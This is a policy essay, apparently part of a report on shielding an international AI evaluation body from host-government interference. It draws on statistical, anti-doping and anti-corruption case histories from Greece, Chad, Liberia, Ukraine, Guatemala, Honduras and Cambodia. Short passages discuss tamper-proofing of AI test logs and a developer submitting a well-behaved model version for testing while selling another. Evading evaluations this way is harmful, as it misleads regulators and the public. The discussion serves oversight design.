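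The Greek government challenged the ruling in June 2023 and withdrew its challenge in July. Georgiou then applied for a new hearing, and in 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to reopen the case. That September a deputy prosecutor proposed annulling the conviction because the earlier court had misread the code. The Supreme Court had annulled the conviction by 14 September 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore reported the decision in *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

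Almost 16 years had passed since he sent the figures to Eurostat. A junior statistician who watched this might choose the more cautious of two defensible methods, and Eurostat would have no reason to object.

ELSTAT itself is now in reasonable shape. According to Ypaithros, an international committee of experts proposed its current president, Athanasios Katsis, and the finance minister appointed him in 2026. This splits control over the appointment. Dnews' *Greece's Historical GDP Data Face Fresh Scrutiny in BIS Study* reports that a study from the Bank for International Settlements found near-perfect agreement between Greek GDP figures since 1995 and those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't a fully independent check because the OECD gets much of its data from national statistical offices.

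### Why Greece's numbers were harder to change

The Moscow laboratory had the only full set of its records, but the information behind the Greek deficit was spread across ministries, hospitals, public companies and banks. Anyone who wanted to lower the reported deficit after November 2010 would have had to persuade Eurostat, which knew the existing calculation in detail, to accept a new one. Greece's creditors could also stop lending.

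Statisticians could recalculate Greece's deficit from the same accounts as often as they liked, but an anti-doping laboratory can retest only what is left in the bottle, and nobody could retest the samples that Rodchenkov had destroyed. At Sochi, repeating the original test would have produced the same clean result, because the urine in the bottles was clean. The investigators had to find out whether the urine in each bottle really came from that athlete on that day.

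Foreign supervisors protected Greece's statistics better than the people who produced them. In 2017 a European Commission spokesman stood by ELSTAT's data for 2010 to 2015 but declined to comment on court proceedings in a member state, according to Proto Thema. Greek ministers gave much the same excuse for not defending Georgiou. Deferring to the courts is usually sensible, and criticism of Greek judges by the Commission might have made things worse for him. But this deference left him to rely on professional associations, his lawyers and his own savings.

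### Protecting staff after they leave

More than half of Georgiou's ordeal came after he left ELSTAT in 2015, when a fixed term and a ban on early dismissal could not have protected him. The usual immunity for staff of international organisations might not have helped either, because agreements such as the treaty for the former Moscow science centre let the host exclude its own nationals from it.

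An AI evaluation body's staff, including local staff, would need lifelong immunity for good-faith findings, and that immunity would have to cover civil claims such as the slander suit. The supervisors could also pay legal costs from a fund held abroad, because even a tester who is certain to win may be unable to afford ten years of lawyers.

Complete immunity would go too far, because a tester might sell a working cyberattack to a criminal group and claim the sale was part of an evaluation. A panel of judges from several countries could decide whether an act was part of the tester's job, and lift the immunity if it was not. The host would probably insist on keeping cases about leaked secrets in its own courts. This is a serious weakness, because a government could call an embarrassing test result a secret.

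The rule about who decides on publication should also be in binding law from the start. In 2010 the clause on sole responsibility was only in a code of practice, and Greek judges were able to convict Georgiou despite it. The EU put the principle into a regulation in 2015, too late to cover the figures he had sent in 2010.

### What AI testers can copy, and what they cannot

AI tests produce raw records, much as laboratory instruments do. A full log contains each question or task, the model's answer, any tools it used, the settings, the model version and the score. Copying the log costs almost nothing. If a minister later claims that the testers exaggerated, another institute can rescore the same answers without access to the model.

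Some logs contain instructions for weapons or attacks, so a host might reasonably refuse to send them abroad in readable form. It could instead send a cryptographic hash of each log, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. Suppose the British institute tests a model on Monday and sends the log's hash to supervisors in Ottawa and Tokyo that evening. If the institute shows them the log a year later, they can recompute the hash and see whether anyone has changed the log.

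A hash can show that a file has changed but cannot restore the original. To restore it, the supervisors need an encrypted copy, with the key split so that, for example, any two of three keyholders can open it together. If only one of the three belongs to the host, the host cannot open the copy alone or stop the others from opening it. A dishonest host could still falsify a log before anyone computed the hash, much as the Moscow laboratory recorded false results from the start. Automatic logging on equipment that the supervisors have inspected would make this harder.

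Other institutes can also repeat AI tests, but models often give different answers to the same question, so small discrepancies prove little. If a model completes 30 of 100 tasks for one institute and 24 of 100 similar tasks for another, chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. With 1,000 tasks each and the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap about once in 400 comparisons. A host that wanted to distort a result slightly would therefore prefer small tests.

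The biggest difference is that a developer can change a model overnight or withdraw it, whereas a frozen urine sample stays the same. If a second institute gets a milder result in June than the first got in March, nobody can be sure without the March version whether the developer improved the safeguards, the first institute made a mistake, or someone interfered.

Testers of an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping their own copy and publishing its hash. They can then be more certain of what they tested than an anti-doping laboratory can be of whose urine it tested. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, testers have to trust the developer about which version they are using. In the equivalent of the Sochi swap, the developer would submit a well-behaved version for testing and sell a different one.

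Developers could agree to keep each tested version available to a second institute for a year, and to publish a hash of its file before testing begins. The hash alone would not prove which version was running, since the testers could not see the file. An inspector on the developer's premises could check the hash against the file on the servers, but companies guard those files closely and might let in only inspectors from their own government.

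## Case histories: funding as protection in Chad, Liberia and Ukraine

WADA's main threat against Russia was exclusion from international sport. In Chad, Liberia and Ukraine, outsiders mostly threatened to withhold money if the government interfered with an institution they wanted to protect. Chad made a new deal within months of losing its World Bank loans, then broke it. Liberia let foreigners countersign its payments until 2009. Ukraine reversed a law against its anti-corruption agencies nine days after passing it.

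### Chad's oil law and the London account

Around 2000, Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, with an average income of about a dollar a day. It had oil but no coast, so it needed a pipeline through Cameroon. A group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil would build one only if an international development agency took part. The World Bank provided about 9% of the estimated $3.7 billion cost, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). The Bank's influence therefore came more from the companies' refusal to go ahead without it than from the money it provided.

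The Bank worried that Chad's government would waste the oil money or spend it on weapons. As part of the deal, Chad's parliament passed the Petroleum Revenue Management Law in 1999. The companies would pay Chad's royalties and dividends into an escrow account, where a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met. The account was at Citibank in London, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

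The account first covered Chad's payments on its pipeline loans, and the law divided what was left. Of every $100 million in royalties, $10 million went into a savings fund for future generations, $4.5 million to the region that produced the oil, and $72 million to "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads. Only $13.5 million went into the general budget, which the government could spend freely.

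Spending from the oil money required approval from a committee called the Collège. Its nine members were a supreme court judge, two senior finance officials, two members of parliament and four representatives of civil society. All of them answered to people inside Chad, and foreigners sat only on separate advisory and monitoring groups. The Collège could not enforce its decisions, and ministries rarely answered its requests for information. In 2008 the government replaced every member except the chair, without consulting the organisations the civil-society members were meant to represent.

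### The change of the law in 2005 and the World Bank's response

An early warning came in August 2000, when the government spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. This broke no rule, because the agreement did not cover bonuses.

Chad began exporting oil in October 2003, about a year ahead of schedule. The original forecasts assumed a price of about $15 a barrel, but the average from 2004 to 2007 was about $65. The government earned almost $4.4 billion from oil between 2003 and 2008, 17 times the forecast.

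In 2005 the government asked the Bank to loosen the law. The Bank refused, but Chad changed the law anyway on 29 December. It abolished the savings fund, used the $36 million in it to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priority sectors. The economics minister argued that the country needed more flexibility to reduce poverty, according to GlobalCapital's *World Bank suspends Chad loans*. The government also had a real security problem, as refugees were arriving from Darfur and rebels attacked the capital in 2006.

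The Bank reacted within eight days. On 6 January 2006 it stopped new loans and grants and suspended about $124 million it had already promised, the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reports. It also froze the government's withdrawals from the London account. Chad's ministers may have been surprised, because donors rarely carry out threats of this kind.

The account had a serious weakness because the oil companies paying into it had their wells and equipment in Chad, where the government could put pressure on them. Chad's ministers could not touch money already in London, but at Chad's request the companies stopped paying into the account for a time, and the Bank granted them a waiver. There were unconfirmed reports that the government had threatened to nationalise their operations. Krasner's design for an oil trust addresses this problem by making companies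 liable to prosecution at home if they pay the host directly.

The two sides reached an interim deal in the spring and a fuller one on 14 July 2006. Chad promised to devote 70% of its budget to priority programmes and to support the Collège, according to a World Bank press release (2006). The Bank resumed its lending, released the account and accepted the end of the savings fund. The new target was stricter on paper than the old one because it covered the whole budget, not just the oil money, but the Bank had given up its best means of enforcing it. In 2007 only about 58% of spending went to the priority sectors, mainly because military spending rose sharply.

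### Chad's early repayment

Chad repaid the Bank's pipeline-related loans, a total of $65.7 million, on 5 September 2008. The Bank's evaluators found that the Bank had asked for the money, so the repayment does not show that Chad bought its way out of supervision. The Bank wanted to leave a project whose arrangements, according to a Bank statement reproduced by Climate Diplomacy, "were not working".

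Chad repaid the Bank easily, which shows how little leverage the Bank still had. The sum was less than two weeks of Chad's oil revenue that year. The $124 million that the Bank suspended in 2006 equaled about two fifths of Chad's oil revenue in 2005 but only a tenth in 2007. In terms of the withdrawal model, the Bank detected the breach and carried out its threat, but the benefit it could withdraw had become too small to matter.

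The evaluators rated the programme's overall outcome unsatisfactory and mainly blamed the government's lack of commitment. They worked for the Bank and so had some incentive to blame the borrower, but they also criticised the rigid spending rules and the Bank's poor supervision of its training projects. They believed Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank. Chad also published unusually clear figures on its oil income, and the producing region got its full share.

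The Bank had the most leverage over Chad before the pipeline was built. Once the oil was flowing, the Bank could not take the pipeline back, and its remaining loans were small. Supervisors of an AI evaluation body would make the same mistake if they paid for a large computing centre in the host country at the start and had nothing more to offer later.

### Liberia: foreign experts who countersigned payments

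After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, officials in the transitional government stole a great deal of public money. European-funded audits and a West African investigation documented the abuses, and major donors threatened to withdraw all their support. In September 2005 the government signed the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP), according to USIP's *Is Liberia’s Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program a "Necessary Intrusion?"*.

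The programme's most unusual feature was co-signature. Foreign experts took posts in important ministries and state-owned companies, and these bodies could not make payments unless the experts also signed. For example, if the port's manager wanted to buy a generator from a cousin's company, the foreign controller would ask for a voucher, a budget line and evidence of competing bids. If any were missing, the controller would refuse to sign and the bank would not pay.

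*Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) assessed the large part of the programme that USAID funded. The controllers had the state companies pay salaries into bank accounts instead of in cash, which exposed some employees who did not exist. At the finance ministry, revenue rose by 37% in the first year after taxpayers began paying through banks. Tighter monitoring of fuel purchases saved the government an estimated $9.5 million in 2009.

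Some of this would probably have happened without foreign signatures. Revenue was recovering from a very low level after a war, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who became president in January 2006, wanted reform. The mining ministry had a foreign adviser but no co-signature, and according to that adviser it still negotiated better terms with mining companies. The evaluators called Sirleaf's support central to the programme's success, although political considerations sometimes made her reluctant to intervene. They also complained that the programme had mostly measured its activities rather than their effects, which makes the size of its contribution hard to judge.

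Liberia had a strong financial reason to finish the programme, since the reward came at the end, unlike with Chad's pipeline. IBI's *Liberia Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program* reports that the country qualified for debt relief from the World Bank and the IMF in 2010, after completing GEMAP and meeting other conditions. IBI was the programme's main contractor and has an interest in presenting it as a success, but the timing of the relief is not in dispute.

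### Whether Liberia's local capacity lasted

In September and October 2009 the foreign controllers at the state companies handed their signing power to Liberians, whom Cohen and colleagues describe as well trained and experienced. The finance ministry's adviser did the same. The evaluators found no sign of slippage over the next six months.

Six months is a short time, especially with foreign advisers still present and an evaluation under way. The evaluators thought the programme's end in August 2010 came too soon for several offices. Ministries still seemed overwhelmed and short of trained staff. Monrovia's city government did not get an adviser until February 2010, and that adviser left for good in April.

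The American government then paid for a five-year, $45 million successor to train staff and strengthen institutions (Addis Tax Initiative, *Governance and Economic Management Support (GEMS)*). It was still under mid-term review four years later (Smith and Dalton 2014, *Mid-Term Performance Evaluation of the Liberia Governance and Economic Management Support*). The donors evidently did not think Liberia could manage without help. The co-signature rules remained in place after their handover, but there is no good evidence that the capacity to apply them would have lasted without more foreign money.

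A co-signing controller can block an improper payment but cannot force an unwilling government to make a proper one. At an AI evaluation body, a foreign co-signer could stop a ministry from moving the testing budget to an export campaign, but could not make the ministry pay for the computing time it had promised. The co-signer should have no say over individual tests, because otherwise a foreign government could protect its own companies by refusing to approve payment for tests of their models.

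### How Ukraine chooses its anti-corruption officials

Ukraine has separate institutions for dealing with high-level corruption. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates, the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) prosecutes, and the High Anti-Corruption Court tries the cases. Foreign governments and organisations nominate experts who help select these institutions' officials and judges, so control over appointments is split. The experts can keep out a candidate whom Ukrainian politicians favour, but they do not run the institutions afterwards.

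On 26 November 2026, 59 Ukrainian civil-society groups argued that reforms had succeeded where the experts had a decisive role and failed where they were absent or could only advise. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian NGOs urge EU to demand stronger reforms* gives the example of the Supreme Court, formed in 2017. A public watchdog concluded that 22% of the court's judges did not meet integrity and ethics standards, but the authorities appointed them anyway. In June 2026 a court sentenced the Supreme Court's former head to five years in prison for bribery.

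The groups are campaigning to keep the experts. Ukraine may also have accepted decisive foreign votes mainly in new institutions, which are easier to staff with honest people than old ones. But the argument fits Matanock's finding that outsiders achieve more when they have the final say. An AI evaluation body would also be a new institution.

### The law of July 2025

On 21 July 2025 the security service and other agencies carried out at least 70 searches aimed at 15 or more NABU employees. NABU said the agencies had no court orders. The agencies mostly cited traffic accidents, and in some cases suspected ties to Russia, according to UNIAN's *Zelenskyy responded for the first time on whether he would intervene*. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, saw the searches as part of a wider campaign. Three days before them, investigators had searched the home of Vitaliy Shabunin, an anti-corruption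 activist and critic of President Volodymyr Zelensky.

Parliament passed the law on 22 July with 263 votes, and Zelensky signed it the same day. It let the prosecutor general, whom the president appoints with parliament's consent, take cases away from NABU, give orders to SAPO's prosecutors and decide alone whether to name a senior official as a suspect. Critics believed the president's office wanted to shield his allies from investigation, according to International IDEA's *Ukraine* (2025). The law did not abolish either agency or dismiss its head, so protecting only the agencies' existence and their heads' terms would not have prevented these changes.

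| Date in 2025 | In Ukraine | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Searches of NABU staff | Ambassadors of the G7 countries voice concern |
| 22 July | Law passed and signed; protests begin | EU enlargement commissioner criticises the vote |
| 23 July | Protests continue | EU leaders ask for explanations |
| 24 July | Zelensky submits a bill to restore the agencies' independence | EU representatives reportedly send the government a message |
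| 25 July | | European Commission announces a smaller aid payment, citing other reforms |
| 28–29 July | | Newspapers report a threat to stop financial support |
| 31 July | Parliament restores the agencies' powers | Commission rules out a freeze |

The new law allowed the prosecutor general to move a NABU case only if objective circumstances, such as wartime conditions, prevented the bureau from working on it. It also required NABU officers to take lie-detector tests. OSW notes that the law kept a disputed rule letting prosecutors get jobs without open competition, though not in anti-corruption cases.

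### Money, EU membership and street protest

Thousands of people protested in Kyiv, Lviv, Odesa and other cities, in the first mass demonstrations against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. OSW credits the protests with the reversal, and the timing supports this. Zelensky submitted his new bill two days after they began, and newspapers did not report the EU's financial threat until several days later.

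But the EU may have made the threat earlier in private. European Pravda's *EU warns Kyiv it will halt funding* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources, mentions an EU message to the prime minister's government on 24 July, the day of Zelensky's bill. Euromaidan Press' *EU Officials demand Ukraine explain controversial anti-corruption law weakening NABU, SAPO* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament had already warned publicly that the law endangered financial aid and Ukraine's hopes of joining the EU.

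The money probably mattered more in the second half of the crisis. Zelensky's bill had calmed the protests, as RBC-Ukraine reported, but parliament could still have rejected or weakened it. The EU aimed its warning at this danger, demanding that parliament cancel the July provisions completely. UBN's *Money for reforms* (2025) reported that the EU might suspend both money from two European development banks and loans funded by the proceeds of frozen Russian assets.

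The EU cut the payment announced on 25 July from €4.5 billion to €3.05 billion. Some people took this as punishment for the July law, but the official reason was that Ukraine had missed three other reforms. According to Transparency International Ukraine, two of these concerned corruption, though neither involved the July law. The cut is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It may still have made the later threat more believable, because it showed that the EU was willing to withhold over a billion euros from a country at war.

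The effect of offering EU membership is the hardest to isolate, because the same institutions also offered money, often in the same statement. Membership was a distant prospect, since the first group of negotiating chapters opened only in June 2026, according to the Ukrainian site Slovo i Dilo. The offer may have worked mainly through the protesters, many of whom wanted to live in an EU country and saw the law as an obstacle to that.

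The three pressures also reinforced each other. The activist Olena Halushka told Gwara Media that the protests pushed the EU to act. A funder can defend a threat more easily when crowds in the country's capital are making the same demand, and the government can hardly dismiss it as foreign bullying. Quite possibly, neither the protests nor the money alone would have produced such a complete and rapid reversal.

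### Ukraine's agencies since the reversal

NABU and SAPO went on to investigate several of the president's allies, but pressure on the two agencies continued in less visible forms. *Days before the EU grades Ukraine, watchdogs flag trouble with a condition* (Katola, 2026) describes a report by Ukrainian organisations that lists NABU staff whom the authorities had suspended, charged, detained or bugged. The report found no new direct attack on the agencies' independence in the past year. However, according to European Pravda, SAPO's head had acknowledged that some detectives were now more careful with cases involving senior officials or the security service. Threatening to stop aid does little against this kind of pressure, because each search or charge has its own legal justification.

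In September 2026, NABU was investigating an alleged criminal group that protected fraudulent call centres, and it suspected an official in the prosecutor general's office of leading the group. The July law would have let the prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, who had held the post since June 2025, take the case away from NABU. Kravchenko resigned on 7 September. A week later, from abroad, he announced that he had signed a notice naming NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, as a suspect. Kravchenko denies wrongdoing, and nobody has charged him.

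Parliament dismissed Kravchenko the next day with 317 votes, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Verkhovna Rada dismisses Prosecutor General Kravchenko*. Zelensky had called for the dismissal. NV's *Brussels reminds Ukraine to introduce competitive selection for prosecutor general* (2026) reports that the European Commission declined to comment on the case against Kryvonos but repeated its demand for an open competition for the post of prosecutor general. This time Ukrainian politicians removed the threat to NABU without a public ultimatum from its funders, though they may have been responding more to the scandal around Kravchenko.

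The EU's pressure has been uneven. In its annual report of 4 November 2026, it called Ukraine a frontrunner for membership but found that a ten-point reform plan from December 2025 was mostly unfulfilled, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms* (2026). It also criticised Ukraine's "continued resistance" to involving international experts in nominating judges. TVN24's *Komisja Europejska stawia warunki Ukrainie* adds that the membership process will stall unless Ukraine strengthens the independence of its courts and law enforcement.

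Yet in September the EU had agreed to pay out money in return for a law on judges' integrity declarations that Ukrainian experts consider a step backwards. A source told the Kyiv Independent that Commission officials had also accepted Ukraine's view that foreign experts should not have a decisive role in choosing Supreme Court judges. The Commission had not responded by the time of publication. If the source is right, the same funder that stopped an open attack in nine days was making concessions on a technical rule about selection panels that few people would protest about in the street.

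On 26 November Zelensky told the BBC that he could not step in to stop the pressure on NABU and SAPO because they are independent institutions. SAPO's head, Oleksandr Klymenko, has said that the president's office could end the media campaign against them "in two minutes".

### What made the difference

| | Chad | Liberia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could withhold | About $124 million, plus access to the London account | Nearly all donor support, later debt relief | Billions of euros and EU membership |
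| Speed of response | Eight days | Threat came before the agreement | Criticism within a day, reported threat within a week |
| Other sources of money | Rapidly growing oil revenue | Very few | Few during the war |
| Support at home | Weak | The president, from 2006 | Mass protests |
| Result | New deal in 2006, broken in 2007 | Controls lasted until a planned handover | Law reversed, pressure continued |

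The size of the benefit matters only relative to the government's other resources. Chad needed its lenders less every month, while Ukraine relied on foreign money to keep its reserves stable, according to Slovo i Dilo. Ukraine's current-account deficit, the gap between what it pays the rest of the world and what it earns from it, was 15.6% of GDP in 2025. The funders' speed does not explain the results, because the World Bank punished Chad about as quickly as the EU threatened Ukraine.

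These cases don't show whether domestic support or the need for outside funding protected the oversight bodies, because Liberia and Ukraine had both and Chad had little of either. Three cases are also too few to show that the two together are reliable protection, and Guatemala's expulsion of its UN-backed commission is a reason not to assume they are.

A rich country with an AI institute would have little need for outside money, like Chad after the oil price rose. It would probably also lack protests like Ukraine's, because people who would march against a law that protects corrupt officials are unlikely to march over a ministry's delay of a report on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The supervisors should therefore offer something that is hard to replace and gives people inside the country a reason to defend the institute.

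### What supervisors of an AI body could withhold besides cash

No supervisor has yet withheld anything from the host of an AI evaluation body over interference, so we can only reason about how strong these levers are. The main difficulty is that most of what a supervisor provides goes to the testers. If a minister wants to bury a report on a national company's model and the supervisors respond by cutting off the testers' computers, the institute will report even less, which helps the minister.

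Computing time is the easiest benefit to switch on and off. Supervisors could let the host use data centres in their own countries and suspend access within a day, and the host could not save up computing time as it can cash. Britain could probably manage without such help because it already has large public computing facilities, but a smaller host might not. The supervisors should guarantee part of the time to the evaluation body whatever happens and give the rest to the host's universities and public laboratories. If the government interfered, the supervisors could suspend the second part, and professors whose experiments had stopped would complain to the science minister.

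Access to unreleased models would be very hard to replace, and Britain's efforts to regain it in 2026 show how much a government can value it. But most supervisors do not control any models. They could promise a host only the access that developers had agreed to let them share, and the United States, home to several of the leading developers, could undercut everyone else's threat to withhold access by offering it to the host directly. Withholding a model also means that one fewer team looks for its dangers before release, so it is a poor response to all but the most serious breaches.

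Supervisors could also recall staff. If six of a body's ten specialists in biological risks came from foreign institutes, the host would struggle to replace them, since AI companies compete for the same people and usually pay more. However, foreign staff are also the most likely to notice interference. Recalling them at the first sign of it would be like removing Liberia's controllers as soon as somebody presented a false invoice. They should stay as long as they can work safely and report what they see, and leave only if the arrangement is ending.

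Recognition of results by other countries looks like the most promising way to discourage interference. Suppose regulators in six other countries agree to accept the body's tests, so a company in the host country needs one evaluation instead of seven. If the host interferes, those regulators stop accepting new reports until an outside panel has checked them. The company then faces six more rounds of testing and has a strong reason to complain to its own government. The body could thus gain some of the domestic support it would otherwise lack, from businesses that ministers listen to.

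The threat would also be believable, because a regulator has its own reasons not to rely on a report that a minister may have edited. But recognition has value only where regulators require tests or buyers ask for them, and a host might discount the threat if its leading company sells mostly at home. Suspension would also harm an honest developer for its government's behaviour, so it should apply only to reports that the interference could have affected.

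Cash would still help protect the body itself. Supervisors could put a year's salaries and computing costs in an escrow account outside the host country, and let the bank pay staff and suppliers directly if the host cut the budget. Chad's experience suggests two precautions. The supervisors should deposit the full amount in advance, so that the host cannot press anyone to stop paying in, and none of the money should come from companies with valuable assets in the host country. The reserve would give the testers time to finish and publish the evaluations they had started, though it would not deter a rich government.

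## Case histories: mixed national and international prosecutors and courts

Ukraine's foreign experts help choose anti-corruption officials and then leave. In Guatemala, Honduras and Cambodia, foreign prosecutors, investigators or judges stayed and worked on individual cases with local colleagues. The Guatemalan and Honduran governments let the mandates of their international commissions expire after the commissions investigated powerful politicians. Cambodia kept its tribunal, but the Cambodian and foreign officials disagreed about three suspects for more than a decade and never tried them.

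### How Guatemala's commission worked

After Guatemala's civil war, criminal networks that had grown out of military intelligence went on killing and stealing with the help of officials. The police counted 2,904 homicides in 2000 and 5,885 in 2006. In December 2006 the government agreed with the United Nations to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala, known by its Spanish initials, CICIG.

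The UN Secretary-General appointed the commissioner, who then hired both foreign and Guatemalan staff. The three commissioners were a Spaniard, a Costa Rican and a Colombian, according to CICIG's 2019 closing report, *Informe final de cierre*. By 2012 the commission had 168 officials (CICIG 2012, fifth annual report). Twenty countries and the European Union paid all its running costs through a trust fund managed by the UN's development agency. A Guatemalan president who disliked the commission therefore could not cut its budget or replace its head.

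The commission could not try anyone, and it relied on Guatemalan police to make arrests. It could advise the public prosecutor on a case, pass it to a special unit in the prosecutor's office, or join the trial as a "complementary prosecutor" alongside the state. The commissioner and the attorney general chose the cases together. The special unit handled more than 100 of the roughly 120 cases the commission supported.

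Much therefore depended on who was attorney general. The first commissioner, Carlos Castresana, found Attorney General Juan Luis Florido uncooperative. The founding agreement allowed the commissioner to demand the removal of officials who refused to help. By Castresana's account, he took a file of Florido's failures to the president, and Florido resigned the next day. Later attorneys general worked closely with the commission. One, Claudia Paz y Paz, recalled that her office's crime-analysis unit grew from 10 analysts to more than 140 staff.

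The commission's weakest protection was its mandate, which lasted only two years at a time. Guatemala renewed it five times.

### What the commission achieved

Convictions came slowly. In October 2013, after six years, CICIG (2013) listed 20, apparently counting cases rather than people. By July 2019 the total had passed 400, with 43% dating from 2018 and 2019. The commission and Guatemalan prosecutors had by then accused more than 1,540 people and identified over 70 criminal networks.

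The commission estimated that about 85% of the charges it brought with the special unit ended in conviction. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Around 660 of the 1,540 accused were still before the courts in July 2019. That leaves about 880 people, and the 400 convictions amount to less than half that number. The estimate presumably excludes people who fled or whose cases ended early. But even the lower figure is impressive for a country where powerful people had seldom faced trial.

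The best-known investigation led prosecutors to President Otto Pérez Molina in 2015, and he resigned while denying any crime, as Crisis Group's *Crutch to Catalyst* (2016) recounts. Mass protests over the commission's findings had helped to force out both him and his vice-president.

### How President Morales ended it

Jimmy Morales won the presidency in 2015 on an anti-corruption platform. *Too Much Success* (Call and Hallock 2020) describes how he turned against the commission after prosecutors indicted his brother and son. By then the investigations had also implicated leading businessmen and members of several parties, which gave former political enemies a common opponent. They ran a media campaign against the commission and hired lobbyists to weaken its support in the United States, its biggest funder. Both American parties had strongly supported the commission, but the Trump administration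 gave some backing to Morales's complaint that it violated national sovereignty.

In August 2018 Morales refused to renew the mandate and barred the commissioner, Iván Velásquez, from entering the country, according to Fundación Carolina, a Spanish foundation. Velásquez had to present the final report by video, iNFOnews reported, and the commission closed after 3 September 2019.

Keeping Velásquez out of Guatemala is hard to reconcile with the founding agreement, which obliged the government to guarantee the staff's freedom of movement. But refusing to renew the mandate broke no promise, so the funders had no breach to punish, and Morales only had to wait a year for the mandate to end. Most of the funders could still have threatened to cut other aid, but the largest funder no longer clearly supported the commission.

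Public support did not save the commission either. Call and Hallock note that its support in polls never fell below 70% in its last years. A president can ignore polls much more easily than crowds in the street, and a mandate that expires on a known date gives people no sudden event to protest.

ILAC, an international consortium of legal organisations, sent a team to Guatemala City three months after the commission closed. The team found that threats against the justice system had already reversed much of the progress (ILAC 2020). The commission had trained its Guatemalan colleagues well but could not protect them after it closed.

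### The Honduran mission

Hondurans demanded a similar commission after learning in 2015 that officials had embezzled hundreds of millions of dollars from the public health system. President Juan Orlando Hernández admitted that some of the money had reached his party's campaign. Under pressure from protests, he negotiated with the Organization of American States (OAS), and they created a smaller and weaker mission, MACCIH, in January 2016 (Univision, *OAS anti-corruption effort set to expire in Honduras after talks collapse*).

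Latin America Reports' *A comprehensive guide to Honduras' anti-corruption commission* explains that the OAS anti-corruption mission in Honduras could not investigate or accuse anyone independently of the country's public prosecutor. According to InSight Crime's *A Death Foretold*, the mission also had to raise money as it went along, and its leaders in Honduras did not fully control staffing. Its head, the Peruvian judge Juan Jiménez, resigned in February 2018. He complained of scarce resources and a new law that in effect shielded officials from investigation, and he accused the OAS secretary general of putting political interests ahead of the mission. An external supervisor can evidently undermine its own people, a risk people overlook when they worry only about host governments.

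A special prosecution unit, created under a later agreement, strengthened the mission. The mission and the unit together brought 14 cases against 133 people, according to the Wilson Center's *When Corruption Funds the Political System*. The Honduran congress, courts and government responded by protecting the accused. Expediente Público reports that the mission's agreement ran for four years and that the two sides could extend it simply by exchanging notes. Hernández let it expire on 19 January 2020, although members of the US Congress from both parties had repeatedly asked him to extend it (Congressional Research Service, *Corruption in Honduras*).

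Honduras fits the Guatemalan pattern closely, but it is not a fully independent test, because Guatemala's commission had closed only four months earlier and Hernández could see what had happened to Morales's foreign support. The comparison still suggests that doubling the length of a mandate makes little difference if the host can let it expire.

### Cambodia's divided court

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, and almost two million people died. Cambodia later asked the UN for help trying the surviving leaders, but its prime minister, Hun Sen, resisted a UN-led court. The two sides compromised on the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), which had Cambodian and foreign judges in every chamber.

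The United Nations agreement with Cambodia, signed in June 2003, gave Cambodians the majority but required more than a simple majority for any decision:

| Chamber | Cambodian judges | Foreign judges | Votes needed | Fewest foreign votes | Fewest Cambodian votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Trial | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Trial | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Supreme Court | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The Cambodian judges needed the vote of at least one foreign judge to decide a case, and the foreign judges needed the votes of two Cambodians. Either group could therefore block the other by voting together. A Cambodian judicial council appointed the foreign judges, but only from a list that the UN supplied.

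The court also had two prosecutors and two investigating judges, one Cambodian and one foreign in each pair. If a pair disagreed about going ahead with a case, either member could ask the Pre-Trial Chamber to settle it. If neither did, or if no decision in the chamber got four votes, the case would proceed. The UN wanted this default because it feared that the Cambodian government would tell its officials whom to spare.

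Cambodia paid the Cambodian staff and provided the building. The UN used voluntary contributions from governments to pay for the foreign staff, the defence lawyers and some other costs. A Cambodian directed the administration, and a deputy appointed by the UN recruited and managed the foreign staff. The UN could stop its help if Cambodia changed the court's structure or made it work in a way that broke the agreement.

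Some of the other clauses would suit an AI evaluation body. Cambodian staff had immunity for their official work even after they left the court, a protection that Greece's chief statistician lacked. The host government also could not interfere with the court's archives, but only until the proceedings ended.

### How the case against Ao An stopped

In November 2008 Robert Petit, the international prosecutor at the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia, wanted to pursue five more suspects, and his Cambodian counterpart, Chea Leang, did not. One of the five was Ao An, a regional Khmer Rouge official. The court could try only senior leaders and "those who were most responsible" for the crimes, and Chea argued that Ao An was neither. Open Society Foundations' *Recent Developments at the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia* (2020) records that the Cambodian government also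 said openly that it did not want these cases.

Neither side won four votes in the Pre-Trial Chamber in August 2009, so the investigation went ahead. Until then, the default rule had worked as the UN intended. The international investigating judge charged Ao An in 2015 and added a charge of genocide in 2016 for the killing of the Cham, an ethnic minority. The Cambodian investigating judge did not actively take part in the investigation.

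On the same day in August 2018, the Cambodian investigating judge dismissed the case against Ao An and the international investigating judge sent him for trial. The two judges had chosen not to ask the Pre-Trial Chamber to settle their disagreement beforehand. If they had asked, the default rule would almost certainly have produced an indictment.

The Pre-Trial Chamber ruled on the appeals in December 2019. All five judges agreed that issuing two conflicting orders was illegal, and they could not rule out that the investigating judges had meant to defeat the default rule. They split by nationality on what should happen next, with the three Cambodian judges upholding the dismissal and the two foreign judges upholding the indictment. In a statement published by the ECCC (2019), the international side argued that an indictment stands unless four judges overturn it, so the case had to go to the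 Trial Chamber.

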